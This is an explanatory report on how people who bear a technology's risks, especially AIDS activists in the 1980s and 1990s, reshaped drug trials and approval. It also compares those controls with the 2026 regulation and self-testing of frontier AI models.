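# How people who bear the risks of new technologies have changed the way those technologies are tested and approved

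## Who decides whether a risky technology is released

Most governments regulate dangerous products rather than letting their makers judge whether they are safe enough. Agencies review new medicines, write crash rules for cars and grant permits for landfills, and courts award damages to people whom products have injured. The people who bear the risks mostly have no vote in these decisions, but over the past half-century AIDS patients, disabled people and residents of polluted neighbourhoods have each pushed regulators to change how they test, approve or site a technology. Bereaved parents who blame AI chatbots for their children's deaths, and campaigners who fear the most capable AI models, are now trying similar methods with AI, which has far fewer rules.

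### Points of control

Premarket approval, the strictest control, bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has judged the evidence on it. Medicines are the standard example. Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* traces the American version to 1937, when a badly prepared antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoned more than 100 people, many of them children. No law then required anyone to test a drug for safety. In 1938 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to review drugs before sale, but a drug could still go on the market if the agency didn't object in time. Since 1962 a drug has needed the agency's explicit approval, and the company has had to show that the drug is safe and, through well-controlled studies, that it works. In practice this means years of trials on people, starting with a small phase 1 trial to find a safe dose,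 followed by larger phase 2 and phase 3 trials to find out whether patients benefit.

No American official approves the safety of a new car before it is sold. Under a 1966 law, the federal traffic safety agency writes standards for brakes, seat belts and much else, and each manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet them. The agency buys and tests some of the cars and can force a recall. People who want safer cars therefore have to get a standard changed, which is slow, but the new standard then binds every manufacturer.

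Factories and landfills need permits, and each permit covers one site, so the argument is about that place and its neighbours. For hazardous waste, the agency must give public notice and take comments before it decides. An operator who is refused in one county can apply in the next, so after a local victory the hazard sometimes ends up there instead.

Lawsuits usually come after the harm. The injured person has to show that the product caused the injury, which can take years. But a suit can force a company to hand over internal documents, and the prospect of paying damages affects how companies design their next products. A few plaintiffs sue earlier. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) describes a suit that asks for a freeze before any catastrophe has happened.

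Controls on the release of new technologies differ most when there is little evidence of safety or harm. Drugs need proof of safety before they can be sold, so an untested drug stays off the market, whereas an untested chatbot can stay on sale until someone proves it harmful.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A regulator with the power to refuse can release something harmful, or it can withhold something useful.

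Thalidomide is the classic case of both a harmful release and a regulator preventing one. The drug went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sleeping pill, and companies also sold it for morning sickness. When the American application reached the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey in 1960, during her first month there, she found the safety evidence inadequate and refused to approve the drug. The American licensee visited her dozens of times, and according to Javorsky, some of her colleagues also criticized her. In 1961, reports of severe birth defects began to arrive from Europe, where the drug was widely used. It had harmed at least 10,000 children. President Kennedy gave Kelsey an award, and Congress passed the 1962 law.

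If thalidomide had been a good drug, Kelsey's delay would have harmed patients, and hardly anyone would have noticed. Suppose a disease kills 20,000 people a year and a new drug would save one in twenty of them. If the drug were delayed by a year, 1,000 people would die whom it would have saved, but none of the 20,000 grieving families could tell whether their relative was one of them. When a drug causes a birth defect, the family can identify the pill the mother took and the company to blame.

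Javorsky, who wants an agency like the FDA for AI, concedes that regulators have little reason to accept risk because they take the political blame for a bad approval. As a sign of the harm, Javorsky cites the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, which fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010 after adjusting for inflation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers probably found the easier drugs first, as Javorsky acknowledges, and the number of approvals per dollar doesn't measure how many patients died waiting.

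A regulator that only lowers its standard for approval withholds fewer useful products but releases more harmful ones. Raising the standard does the opposite. Better or faster evidence can reduce both errors. Affected people have campaigned for lower standards and for better trials, often in the same leaflet, and the difference matters when judging the results.

With AI, it is hard even to estimate what people lose when a system is withheld. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that policymakers have focused on the risks of AI systems and done much less to find out whether they deliver benefits. The makers of general-purpose models also rarely make a specific claim that anyone could check, whereas a drug company has to name the disease its drug is meant to treat.

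### The people affected

Here, a technology's affected population means the people who mostly bear its harms or the harms of withholding it. They are not always the users. A patient who takes a pill gets both the benefit and the side effects, but employers, police forces and banks often use AI on other people. According to the AI Now Institute, those people may not know about it and may have no means of redress.

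Affected people also want different things. Some want a technology sooner, which means asking an agency to relax a power it already has. Others want a technology stopped or made safer, which often means asking for a power that no agency has yet, or asking an agency to use one it has declined to use. People can move between these groups. A dying patient may want early access to an experimental drug and, a year later, a proper trial of whether it works.

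AIDS activists campaigned mainly to get drugs sooner. The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), which activists founded in New York in 1987, challenged the testing system that had grown out of the 1962 law. *HIV/AIDS Treatment Regulation* (Stubblefield, 2026) recounts that an FDA official thought it would be unethical to release AIDS drugs before proper evaluation. ACT UP replied that withholding them from dying people was itself unethical. Its members wanted shorter approval times, access to drugs that had safely passed phase 1, an end to placebos for people with a fatal disease, and trials that included everyone AIDS was killing. They protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and in 1992 the agency adopted accelerated approval, which lets a drug onto the market on early evidence while the company finishes testing it. The activists do not deserve all the credit for this change, because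 the Reagan administration also wanted lighter regulation for the sake of drug companies, and in 1981 it had put the FDA's rules under the supervision of the White House budget office.

Disabled people have mostly fought over product standards and discrimination law. Blind pedestrians could not hear hybrid and electric cars coming, because the cars are nearly silent at low speed. Congress passed a law on the problem in 2010, and in 2016 the traffic safety agency issued a standard that requires these cars to make a sound. Other cases involve the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which forbids discrimination. In 1992 the federal government cited the act in rejecting Oregon's plan to rank the treatments that Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, would pay for. That dispute was about who could get treatments after the FDA had reviewed them.

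Residents of polluted neighbourhoods have fought mainly over permits. In 1978 North Carolina chose Warren County, a poor and mostly Black part of the state, for a landfill to hold soil contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. When trucks began bringing in the soil in 1982, police arrested more than 500 protesters, and the dumping went ahead. The protest helped start the environmental justice movement, which argues that officials put hazards where people have the least power to refuse them. A 1986 federal law made companies report the toxic chemicals they release, and a 1994 presidential order told agencies to consider the effects of their decisions on minority and low-income communities. President Trump revoked the 1994 order in January 2025.

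Some of these campaigns backfired, meaning that they left the people they spoke for worse off by those people's own stated aims. If patients demand early access to a drug in order to live longer, and the drug shortens their lives, the campaign has backfired. If the agency refuses them access, the campaign has failed but not backfired. Harm to other people, such as residents of the next county, may be serious, but it does not count as backfire. Judging whether a campaign backfired also requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the campaign, and the evidence for that is often poor.

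### How a frontier AI model reaches the public

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Before a company deploys one (makes it available to users), it runs evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour. As of late 2026, the company that built the model runs most of these tests and decides whether to deploy it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, shows a developer making this decision itself. A system card is a developer's description of a model and its test results. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. The company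 judged, "with some uncertainty", that the new model had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one, and released it with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. It did so even though it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low". Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and interpreted the results, and did not need anyone outside the company to agree.

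The safeguards matter because developers now release one model in several forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has filters against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

Outsiders do some testing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Mythos 5.2 before its release in November and concluded that it was substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers. METR was not paid, which helps its independence, but it relied on access through Anthropic's programming interface and on information that Anthropic chose to provide. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the text. Unlike an FDA reviewer assessing a drug, METR could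 not demand data or block the release.

Developers can also restrain themselves. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a safety committee that can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. The group calls this "limited evidence" that the oversight works, which seems about right because it rests on two requests whose details remain mostly private.

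Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have placed legal duties on developers of frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, defends their common approach of making developers disclose what they do, on the ground that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) sets out the reporting deadlines in California and New York. Illinois went further in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, which requires yearly audits of developers' safety practices by independent third parties (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The audits start in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, July 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

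| Law | In force | Published safety framework | Reports of safety incidents | Independent audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Required | Within 15 days | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Required | Within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Required | Required | Yearly from 2028 |

In a safety framework, a developer describes which risks it tests for and what it will do about them. The laws have had some effect on what companies publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a new framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. None of the three laws makes a company wait for a state official's approval. The laws' future is also somewhat uncertain, because President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, according to The Markup's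 *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

No federal regulator has to approve a frontier model before release, either. An order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that one clause expressly rules out mandatory licensing. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft included a compulsory 90-day review, and Trump rejected it in May.

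The US government has intervened all the same. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June after testing by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. The company told Quartz (2026) that none of them found a universal way round the safeguards. Days later it took both models offline to comply with a federal directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that on 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 stayed unavailable, and that OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained of "No law. No process. No oversight." A White House official later denied that the White House approves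 releases, in a CNBC story reprinted as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

An AI company can need the government's consent in practice even though no law requires it, and outsiders have little they can examine or challenge. In contrast, drug applicants know what evidence the FDA wants, and so do patients who think the FDA is wrong. The White House settled its voluntary testing framework for AI in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Several bills in Congress would give a federal regulator the legal power to block a dangerous model, but none had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

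## How AIDS activists became credible to scientists

Most of the people who protested outside the FDA in October 1988 had no scientific training. Two years later the *New England Journal of Medicine* published articles by prominent statisticians and a leading AIDS researcher that recommended much of what the activists wanted in the design of drug trials. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein 1995), a sociological study that draws on interviews with activists and scientists, traces this success to four tactics. Activists learned the technical language, spoke for the patients whose cooperation the trials needed, combined moral arguments with arguments about method, and took sides in disputes that scientists were already having. The result was lay expertise, technical knowledge that people without formal credentials acquire and get specialists to accept.

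At first the activists mostly wanted faster approval. By the late 1980s they had realized that faster approval was little use when there were few drugs to approve, so they turned to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which ran the government's AIDS trials under the immunologist Anthony Fauci. The programme had begun badly. Fauci had promised 1,000 patients in trials by the start of 1987, but in April there were only 350, according to *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996). Demonstrations could draw attention to delays, but they were a poor way to criticize the details of a trial, such as its entry criteria.

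### The Treatment and Data Committee

The Treatment and Data Committee of ACT UP's New York chapter handled the science. Iris Long, who had been a pharmaceutical chemist for twenty years, taught the others. Mark Harrington, a more typical member, had studied German art and film at Harvard and was writing film scripts when he discovered ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for members.

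Unlike medical students, the activists often began with the protocol (the written plan) of a trial that patients were thinking of joining, and worked back from there to how the drug acted, how the virus multiplied and which committee had approved the study. Brenda Lein, a San Francisco activist, took home a foot-high stack of papers from an early meeting and didn't understand a word. After about ten readings, Lein decided that medicine was a subculture, like surfing, and that you just had to pick up the lingo.

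Harrington, Long and four others wrote the committee's *FDA Action Handbook* for the ordinary members who would take part in the 1988 protest. Its 35 pages covered the agency's history, the standard steps of drug approval and the groups that trials left out, such as women, prisoners and people with haemophilia. It was also propaganda, with a section of "Drug Horror Stories". But when the activists met FDA officials two weeks after the protest, they picked about five of their forty demands and knew those thoroughly, recalled David Barr, a lawyer in the group.

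Researchers noticed that some activists had learned the science. Douglas Richman, a virologist who ran AIDS trials in San Diego, told Epstein that he would have punished a medical student for a talk as inaccurate as Harrington's first one, but that Harrington had since become a "very sophisticated important contributor". Fauci said that some activists had no idea what they were talking about and that others were brilliant. Both men were speaking in 1994, when activists already sat on the committees that ran the trials and everyone had a reason to be polite, though Richman was blunt about Harrington's first talk. Epstein attributes the activists' credibility to researchers' professional norms, which obliged them to answer an argument on its merits once somebody had put it in scientific terms, even if that person had a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, as Lein did.

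### Patients who broke the rules

Fluency got the activists a hearing. Their bargaining power came from the fact that a trial only works if its patients follow the instructions.

In the 1986 trial of AZT, which became the first approved drug against HIV, researchers gave AZT to 145 patients and identical-looking placebo capsules to 137 others. Neither the patients nor their doctors were supposed to know who had which. Some patients pooled their pills so that each would get at least some of the drug. Patients in Miami opened the capsules and tasted them to tell which they had, because AZT was bitter and the placebo was sweet. The manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, told its chemists to make the placebo bitter too. Patients in Miami and San Francisco then reportedly took their pills to local chemists for analysis.

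Even moderate cheating can make a drug's benefit much harder to detect. Suppose that 20 percent of untreated patients die within a year and that a drug cuts this to 10 percent. If a quarter of the placebo group get hold of the drug, and a quarter of the drug group stop taking it, the death rates become 17.5 and 12.5 percent. The gap shrinks from ten points to five. Because the number of patients a trial needs rises roughly with the inverse square of the gap, researchers would need about four times as many people to detect the drug's effect.

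Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco treatment group Project Inform, argued that wider access to experimental drugs would help researchers too. FDA officials worried that nobody would join the trials if patients could get the drugs elsewhere. Delaney told a 1988 meeting of infectious disease specialists that the restrictions were wrecking the trials, because desperate people lied or paid bribes to get in, secretly took other drugs, and dropped out when they found they were on the placebo. If patients had another source of the drugs, he said, those who still volunteered would be more likely to follow the rules. By the following June, Fauci had changed his mind. He told reporters that researchers didn't need "to hold a gun to [patients'] heads", and he backed parallel track, which would give unapproved drugs to patients outside a trial while the trial continued.

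It is unclear how much cheating there was. Researchers said that blood tests had found few placebo patients taking the real drug. Paul Volberding, who led a later AZT trial with about 1,500 participants, called drug sharing "an incredibly small problem". Sharing also tends to hide a drug's benefit, so if it happened in the first AZT trial, which recorded 19 deaths on the placebo and one on AZT, the evidence for the drug is if anything stronger. The activists' power came more from researchers' fear that cheating would damage future trials than from proof that it had damaged earlier ones.

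Activists could also help to fill a trial. According to United in Anger, a study guide to a documentary about ACT UP, an offshoot of the Treatment and Data Committee called the AIDS Treatment Registry built a database of AIDS drug trials. It also published a booklet explaining what a trial was and what to ask before joining one. Researchers who wanted patients to enrol and stay therefore had good reason to talk to the activists first.

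The activists' credibility depended on researchers believing that they spoke for patients in general, which was doubtful. Donald Abrams, a gay man who ran AIDS trials in San Francisco, asked what right they had to represent a community he also belonged to. Michelle Roland, an activist who later went to medical school, told Epstein, "I never represented 'people with AIDS.' I represented activists."

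### Clean trials and messy ones

The longest argument was about who could enter a trial and what else they could take while they were in it.

Many researchers had good reasons for wanting strict rules about who could join a trial and what other medicines participants could take. If patients differ a lot in how sick they are, their results will vary for reasons unrelated to the drug, and that variation can hide a real effect. If patients take other medicines, it is harder to tell what helped. So the researchers admitted only people whose laboratory results fell within set limits, turned away many who had taken certain drugs before, and sometimes threatened to expel participants who took even an aspirin without permission.

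Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, was going blind from a viral infection of the retina, but he could not join a trial of a drug for it because he had already tried a different one. Sutton said that clean data "punishes people for trying to treat early", and that his roommate was putting off treatment to remain eligible for a better trial. Participants in one AZT trial could not take medicine to prevent pneumonia, a common cause of death in AIDS. The rules also made trials hard to fill. Jim Eigo of the Treatment and Data Committee described a New York site that screened 150 people for a trial of the antiviral drug ddI and found three who were eligible. Some patients lied to get round the rules, so insisting on clean data could make the results less reliable than those of a looser trial.

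Doctors had been arguing about how strictly to control clinical trials before AIDS. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor, distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients under tight control, from "pragmatic" trials, which include the varied patients and conditions of ordinary practice to help doctors choose treatments. An ethicist described the distinction in a 1986 book, and John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, passed it on to his readers in 1988. It gave activists a scientifically respectable argument for the pragmatic trials they already wanted.

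The activists found allies among the statisticians in June 1989, when they brought ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989) to the international AIDS conference in Montreal. Staley, an ACT UP member, recalled in *25 Years Ago* (2014) that the document "wowed the researchers in attendance". Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for NIAID's AIDS trials, gave Epstein a less enthusiastic and more believable account. She was almost afraid to approach the men handing it out, and most of her margin notes expressed dismay at what they had failed to understand. But in places she wondered why NIAID wasn't already doing what they proposed. She took the document back to her colleagues and soon invited activists to join their discussions.

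David Byar, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, supplied the technical argument. When researchers assign patients to treatments at random, differences between patients tend to spread evenly across the groups, including unmeasured ones. Patients can therefore take medicine against pneumonia without spoiling the comparison. Byar also wanted trials to admit people with abnormal laboratory results, since doctors would be giving them the drug if it worked and needed to know whether they could tolerate it. Volberding pointed out that this would make trials less efficient, because narrow entry rules give a quicker answer, though about fewer kinds of people.

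Activists also made a moral case for broader trials. In 1989 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Black and Latino people made up 42 percent of adult AIDS patients in the United States but only 20 percent of those in the government's trials. For people who injected drugs, the figures were 28 and 11 percent. Leaving these groups out was unfair if a trial offered a chance of treatment, and it was also poor science if doctors were going to prescribe the drug to them. But Ellen Cooper of the FDA pointed out that patients differ in many ways, and that there was no scientific reason to assume that race or sex would be the difference that mattered for a given drug. Not everyone wanted to be in a trial, either, and many Black Americans remembered the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

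By October 1990 the pragmatic side had largely won. In the *New England Journal*, Byar and other statisticians called for flexible entry rules and for patients to help plan trials. In the same issue, Thomas Merigan, a Stanford researcher in the government's trial network, argued that no participant should go without treatment for AIDS-related infections.

The activists probably made these changes happen sooner, but they were not solely responsible for them. Many of the changes were already standard in cancer research, and Ellenberg said that the activists wanted "pretty much" what the statisticians wanted and expected to get eventually. When people said that Byar's recommendations were old news, he replied that there was "plenty of evidence that if they knew it, they weren't using it". The activists would have found it much harder to win if the profession had been united against them.

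In 1988 the handbook called any use of placebos in seriously ill people unethical, but by 1994 nearly all the treatment activists accepted placebos where no treatment had yet been shown to work. One alternative was to compare patients on a new drug with the records of patients from a few years before. But people with AIDS were living longer as doctors got better at managing the disease, so a useless drug might have looked effective in that comparison.

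### Testing a drug themselves

Activists also produced their own evidence. Their most successful effort involved pentamidine, which patients inhaled as a mist to prevent pneumocystis pneumonia, the deadliest infection in people with AIDS. NIAID's researchers rated a trial of it a high priority in February 1987, then spent more than a year rewriting the protocol and negotiating with the manufacturer, Lyphomed, before they began recruiting patients in June 1988.

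In May 1987 Michael Callen and other activists had asked Fauci to issue guidelines recommending the drug in the meantime. Fauci refused because there was no evidence that it worked. Callen went back to New York and told the board of the Community Research Initiative, which people with AIDS had just founded with sympathetic doctors, "We're going to have to test it ourselves." In San Francisco a consortium of local doctors ran its own trial after NIAID turned down its request for funding. The trial compared three doses without a placebo, which can still show that a drug works if patients on a higher dose fall ill less often.

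FDA officials visited the New York group and went through its methods and paperwork. In 1989 the agency approved inhaled pentamidine, the first time it had approved a drug solely on data from community-based research.

Whether this counts as lay expertise is debatable. Doctors ran both studies, and Abrams, a university researcher, headed the San Francisco group. The patients' contribution was clearest in New York, where they helped choose the trials and set the policy on placebos. The question also suited small clinics, because a family doctor can record whether a patient gets pneumonia. The clinics could not have run a trial that depended on sophisticated laboratory tests.

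### Who got a hearing

The activists who became credible to scientists already had a good deal in common with them. The sociologist Gilbert Elbaz surveyed 413 members of ACT UP New York and found that 80 percent were men, 78 percent were white and 35 percent had done some postgraduate study. Gay men in the big cities also had their own newspapers, organisations and doctors before the epidemic began. People with haemophilia, many of whom had caught HIV from contaminated blood products, had little of this, as only about one person in ten thousand has the condition and they live far apart. Jonathan Wadleigh, who was often the only person with haemophilia at ACT UP meetings in Boston, still used the same methods. He fought rules that excluded anyone with raised liver enzymes from trials, because people with haemophilia often have them.

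Women in ACT UP had much more trouble than the men getting access to officials. Maxine Wolfe of the New York chapter's Women's Caucus recalled that the men were routinely meeting NIAID officials when the women had to stage a sit-in to get a single meeting. The government's definition of AIDS left out illnesses that only women get, such as pelvic inflammatory disease, so some women with HIV could not claim the benefits that came with a diagnosis. Officials said they lacked the data to change the definition, but researchers had largely kept women out of the trials that might have supplied it. The women eventually got the definition changed.

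Inside ACT UP, the people who had learned the science drew away from those who hadn't. Elbaz called the two groups "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. One member described committee meetings around 1990 at which a few people talked in acronyms and complained of overwork while twenty or thirty others sat silently at the back. Some members of the Women's Caucus proposed a six-month moratorium on meetings with government officials. Harrington could not believe it, because the group had spent years demanding to be included. In 1992 the core of the committee left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG), a smaller organisation with a more exclusive membership. Barr found leaving painful, but said people could run a participatory democracy with 900 people in the room for only so long.

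### Lay experts and ordinary experts

Some sociologists regard "lay expert" as a contradiction, since a person who has mastered a subject is no longer a layperson. The history of AIDS activism partly supports them. The leading activists came to trust formal trials and pharmaceutical products more, and alternative remedies less. Several moved back towards the strict trials they had once attacked, because they wanted firm answers. By 1994 TAG disagreed with other activists over how much evidence a new drug needed.

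Epstein accepts most of this. The activists could hardly have sat on the committees without moving closer to the researchers' view of the world. But Epstein found little or no evidence that they had been co-opted in any fundamental sense, and argues that they brought knowledge the researchers lacked, which came from being patients or living among them. Fauci said that they probably had "a better feel for what a workable trial was" than the investigators. He seems right about trial design, and a change of mind about placebos looks more like learning than co-optation. Still, members who couldn't follow the science had no easy way to tell which it was.

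A separate worry is capture, in which industry money steers a campaign group towards the industry's interests. In 1992 TAG accepted a small donation from Burroughs Wellcome and arranged a $1 million grant from the company for community-based research, and opponents of AZT attacked groups that took such money. The money doesn't seem to have made TAG timid with drug companies in general. Early in 1993 TAG and ACT UP New York threatened a boycott of Hoffman-LaRoche, which was holding back a promising new drug.

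The activists' move beyond trials was a better test of Epstein's answer. In 1992 Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves, another TAG member, reviewed the AIDS grants of the National Institutes of Health, NIAID's parent body, because they had concluded that the shortage of good drugs began in basic research. They conceded in their report that activists' expertise in trials "came out of lived experience" and that most of them had no comparable expertise in laboratory science. Being patients had taught them which trials people would join, but little about how the virus destroys the immune system. They had more success with Congress, where Senator Edward Kennedy used their report as the basis for an amendment to strengthen the office that coordinated federal AIDS research.

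## How AIDS activists won earlier access to drugs

Between 1987 and 1992 the FDA loosened its rules on drugs for deadly diseases five times. Three changes let patients take unapproved drugs, and two let the agency approve drugs on less evidence. *The FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient* (Grossman, 2015) traces most of these changes.

| Date | Change | What it allowed | Evidence required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
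| May 1987 | Treatment IND rule | Companies could supply a drug that was still in trials, and charge for it | Some reason to think that it may work |
| July 1988 | Personal imports | Patients could bring in three months' supply of an unapproved drug | None |
| October 1988 | Faster review (Subpart E) | Approval without phase 3 trials | Phase 2 trials |
| Proposed May 1990, final April 1992 | Parallel track | Companies could give a drug to people who could not join its trials | Phase 1 trials and early signs of benefit |
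| December 1992 | Accelerated approval | Approval before anyone knew whether patients lived longer | An effect on a surrogate endpoint |

### Drugs without approval

Before a company can test a new drug on people, it must file an investigational new drug application, or IND. Ordinarily, only trial participants can then take the drug. The FDA had long made exceptions for very sick patients, a practice known as compassionate use. More than 4,800 people got AZT this way before the FDA approved it in March 1987 (Davis and Abraham 2013, *The Political Economy of 'Innovative' Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era*). That was at least a third of the Americans who had AIDS at the time.

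The treatment IND rule turned these exceptions into a procedure. A company could supply an experimental drug to patients who had a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no satisfactory alternative, and could charge enough to cover its costs. The rule set a low standard of evidence for immediately life-threatening diseases. Edgar and Rothman (1990) explain in *New Rules for New Drugs* that the commissioner had to allow this use unless the evidence gave no reasonable basis for thinking that the drug "may be effective" or the drug would expose patients to an unreasonable extra risk.

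In practice the FDA was stricter. *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution* (Grossman, 2016) reports that by July 1988 the agency had granted only one of four requests for AIDS-related drugs. According to *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (Levi, 1991), a history that draws on interviews with the people involved, patient advocates complained that the FDA wanted almost as much evidence for a treatment IND as for full approval. When the agency did release trimetrexate, another AIDS-related drug, it restricted access so tightly that activists protested, and it loosened the restrictions after heated hearings in Congress. Patients also depended on the manufacturer, which could decide not to apply, perhaps because it did not want to open its accounts to the FDA or feared lawsuits if the drug turned out to be toxic.

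In July 1988 Frank Young, the FDA commissioner, told a gay and lesbian health conference that Americans could import up to three months' supply of unapproved drugs for their own use, in person or by post, if they named an American doctor who would supervise the treatment. The policy covered every disease and required no evidence that the drug worked. Edgar and Rothman called it the greatest concession to patients' choice. It was less new than it sounded, because the FDA's staff manual had allowed small personal imports since 1977, as Grossman notes, and AIDS patients were already smuggling drugs in. The agency still stopped anything that looked like a business. When a Canadian company planned to cut its price for dextran sulfate, an underground AIDS remedy, and make it easier for Americans to order by post, the FDA intervened immediately.

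### The protest and the rule that followed it

On 11 October 1988 about 1,000 people protested at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Some lay on the ground with hand-painted tombstones, one of which read "I got the Placebo". Police arrested 176 people, and an estimated 550 employees stayed away from work. Eight days later the agency issued a rule, known as Subpart E, that sped up approval of drugs for life-threatening and severely debilitating diseases.

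The rule came eight days after the protest, too soon for the protest to have produced it. According to Davis and Abraham, Vice-President George Bush, who headed the Reagan administration's Task Force on Regulatory Relief, had asked Young for such a rule in July. They add that the FDA had no pending applications for new AIDS drugs in October 1988, so it was not delaying any. That is a little unfair to the protesters, because one of their grievances was ganciclovir, a drug for an eye infection that was blinding people with AIDS. An FDA committee had advised against approving it in 1987. The protest probably had more effect afterwards, when activists began to negotiate with FDA officials over details.

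Under Subpart E, a company could agree with the FDA on the design of its trials in advance, and the agency could approve the drug after phase 2. This saved the one to three years that phase 3 usually took. The FDA had already approved AZT after a single phase 2 trial and a review of three and a half months. The rule also required reviewers to consider how severe the disease was and whether patients had any other treatment.

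### When release beats waiting

A made-up example shows why the severity of the disease matters. Suppose that 10,000 people have a fatal disease. A new drug will save 2,000 of them if it works, and its side effects will kill 200 of them if it doesn't. The FDA can release the drug now or wait for another trial, which will finish too late for these patients. If *p* is the chance that the drug works, releasing it now saves 2,000 × *p* people on average and kills 200 × (1 − *p*). It saves more people than it kills when *p* is more than 200/2,200, or about 9 percent.

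Suppose the disease is milder, so that a drug that works would save only 80 of the 10,000, while one that fails would still kill 200. Release is better only when *p* is more than 200/280, or about 71 percent. A regulator who applied one standard of proof to both diseases would be too cautious about the first or not cautious enough about the second.

Real drugs often fell between these thresholds. Levi reports that about 29 percent of drugs dropped out after phase 1, another 39 percent failed in phase 2, and 3 to 5 percent failed in phase 3. If these are shares of all the drugs that entered trials, a drug that had just finished phase 1 had about a 40 percent chance of getting through the rest, well above the threshold for the fatal disease but far below the one for the milder disease. A drug that had finished phase 2 had a chance of between 84 and 91 percent, enough for both. These figures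 are rough, since companies also abandon drugs for commercial reasons.

The example leaves out the effect of early release on the trial. If patients can get the drug elsewhere, the trial may fill more slowly, making later patients wait longer for an answer. Suppose the delay causes 300 more deaths whether or not the drug works. The threshold for the fatal disease then rises from 9 percent to about 23 percent (500/2,200). Activists and researchers disagreed mainly about how much harm early release would do by slowing trials. Researchers thought the harm would be large, whereas activists such as Martin Delaney thought early release might even help the trials.

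### ddI and the parallel track

The first real test of earlier access was ddI (didanosine), a close relative of AZT. Jim Eigo and other members of ACT UP had already presented a plan called parallel track to officials at NIAID in April 1988. It would let people who could not join a drug's trials and had no reasonable alternative get the drug from the start of phase 2. Levi shows that activists spent more than a year persuading Anthony Fauci before he endorsed the plan in June 1989, although Edgar and Rothman credited the idea to him.

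Fauci announced his support for the scheme without warning the FDA, the only agency that could authorise it. Young promptly told the press that he had been pushing for it just as hard. One activist described Young as "tired of being out-Fauci-ed". Levi calls this a bidding war for the activists' support, and it gave them an advantage that was partly luck.

At the Montreal AIDS conference that month, researchers presented promising early results for ddI, which seemed to lack the worst side effects of AZT. Its manufacturer, Bristol-Myers, had no legal duty to give it to anyone outside a trial. The company seems to have sincerely believed in the drug, but it also had commercial reasons to cooperate. Free distribution would introduce ddI to most of the country's AIDS doctors at a stage when companies could not normally promote a drug. It would also earn the company goodwill at a time when activists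 were attacking Burroughs Wellcome over the price of AZT.

In late July the FDA, the National Institutes of Health, Bristol-Myers, activists and community doctors met in New York. The activists wanted to let anyone who understood the risk take ddI, while the company and the FDA had wanted a narrow release. They agreed to offer it to patients with "no other options" and spent the next two months working out which patients qualified.

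On 28 September 1989, the government announced that researchers would recruit about 2,600 people for three trials of the drug ddI. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Widespread Use of Experimental AIDS Drug Approved*, one trial would compare ddI with AZT in people who had taken little or no AZT, another would compare them in people who had taken AZT for at least a year, and the third would compare doses of ddI in people who could not tolerate AZT. Meanwhile, Bristol-Myers would give ddI free to patients who could not tolerate AZT or were getting sicker on it, if they did not qualify for a trial or lived too far from one.

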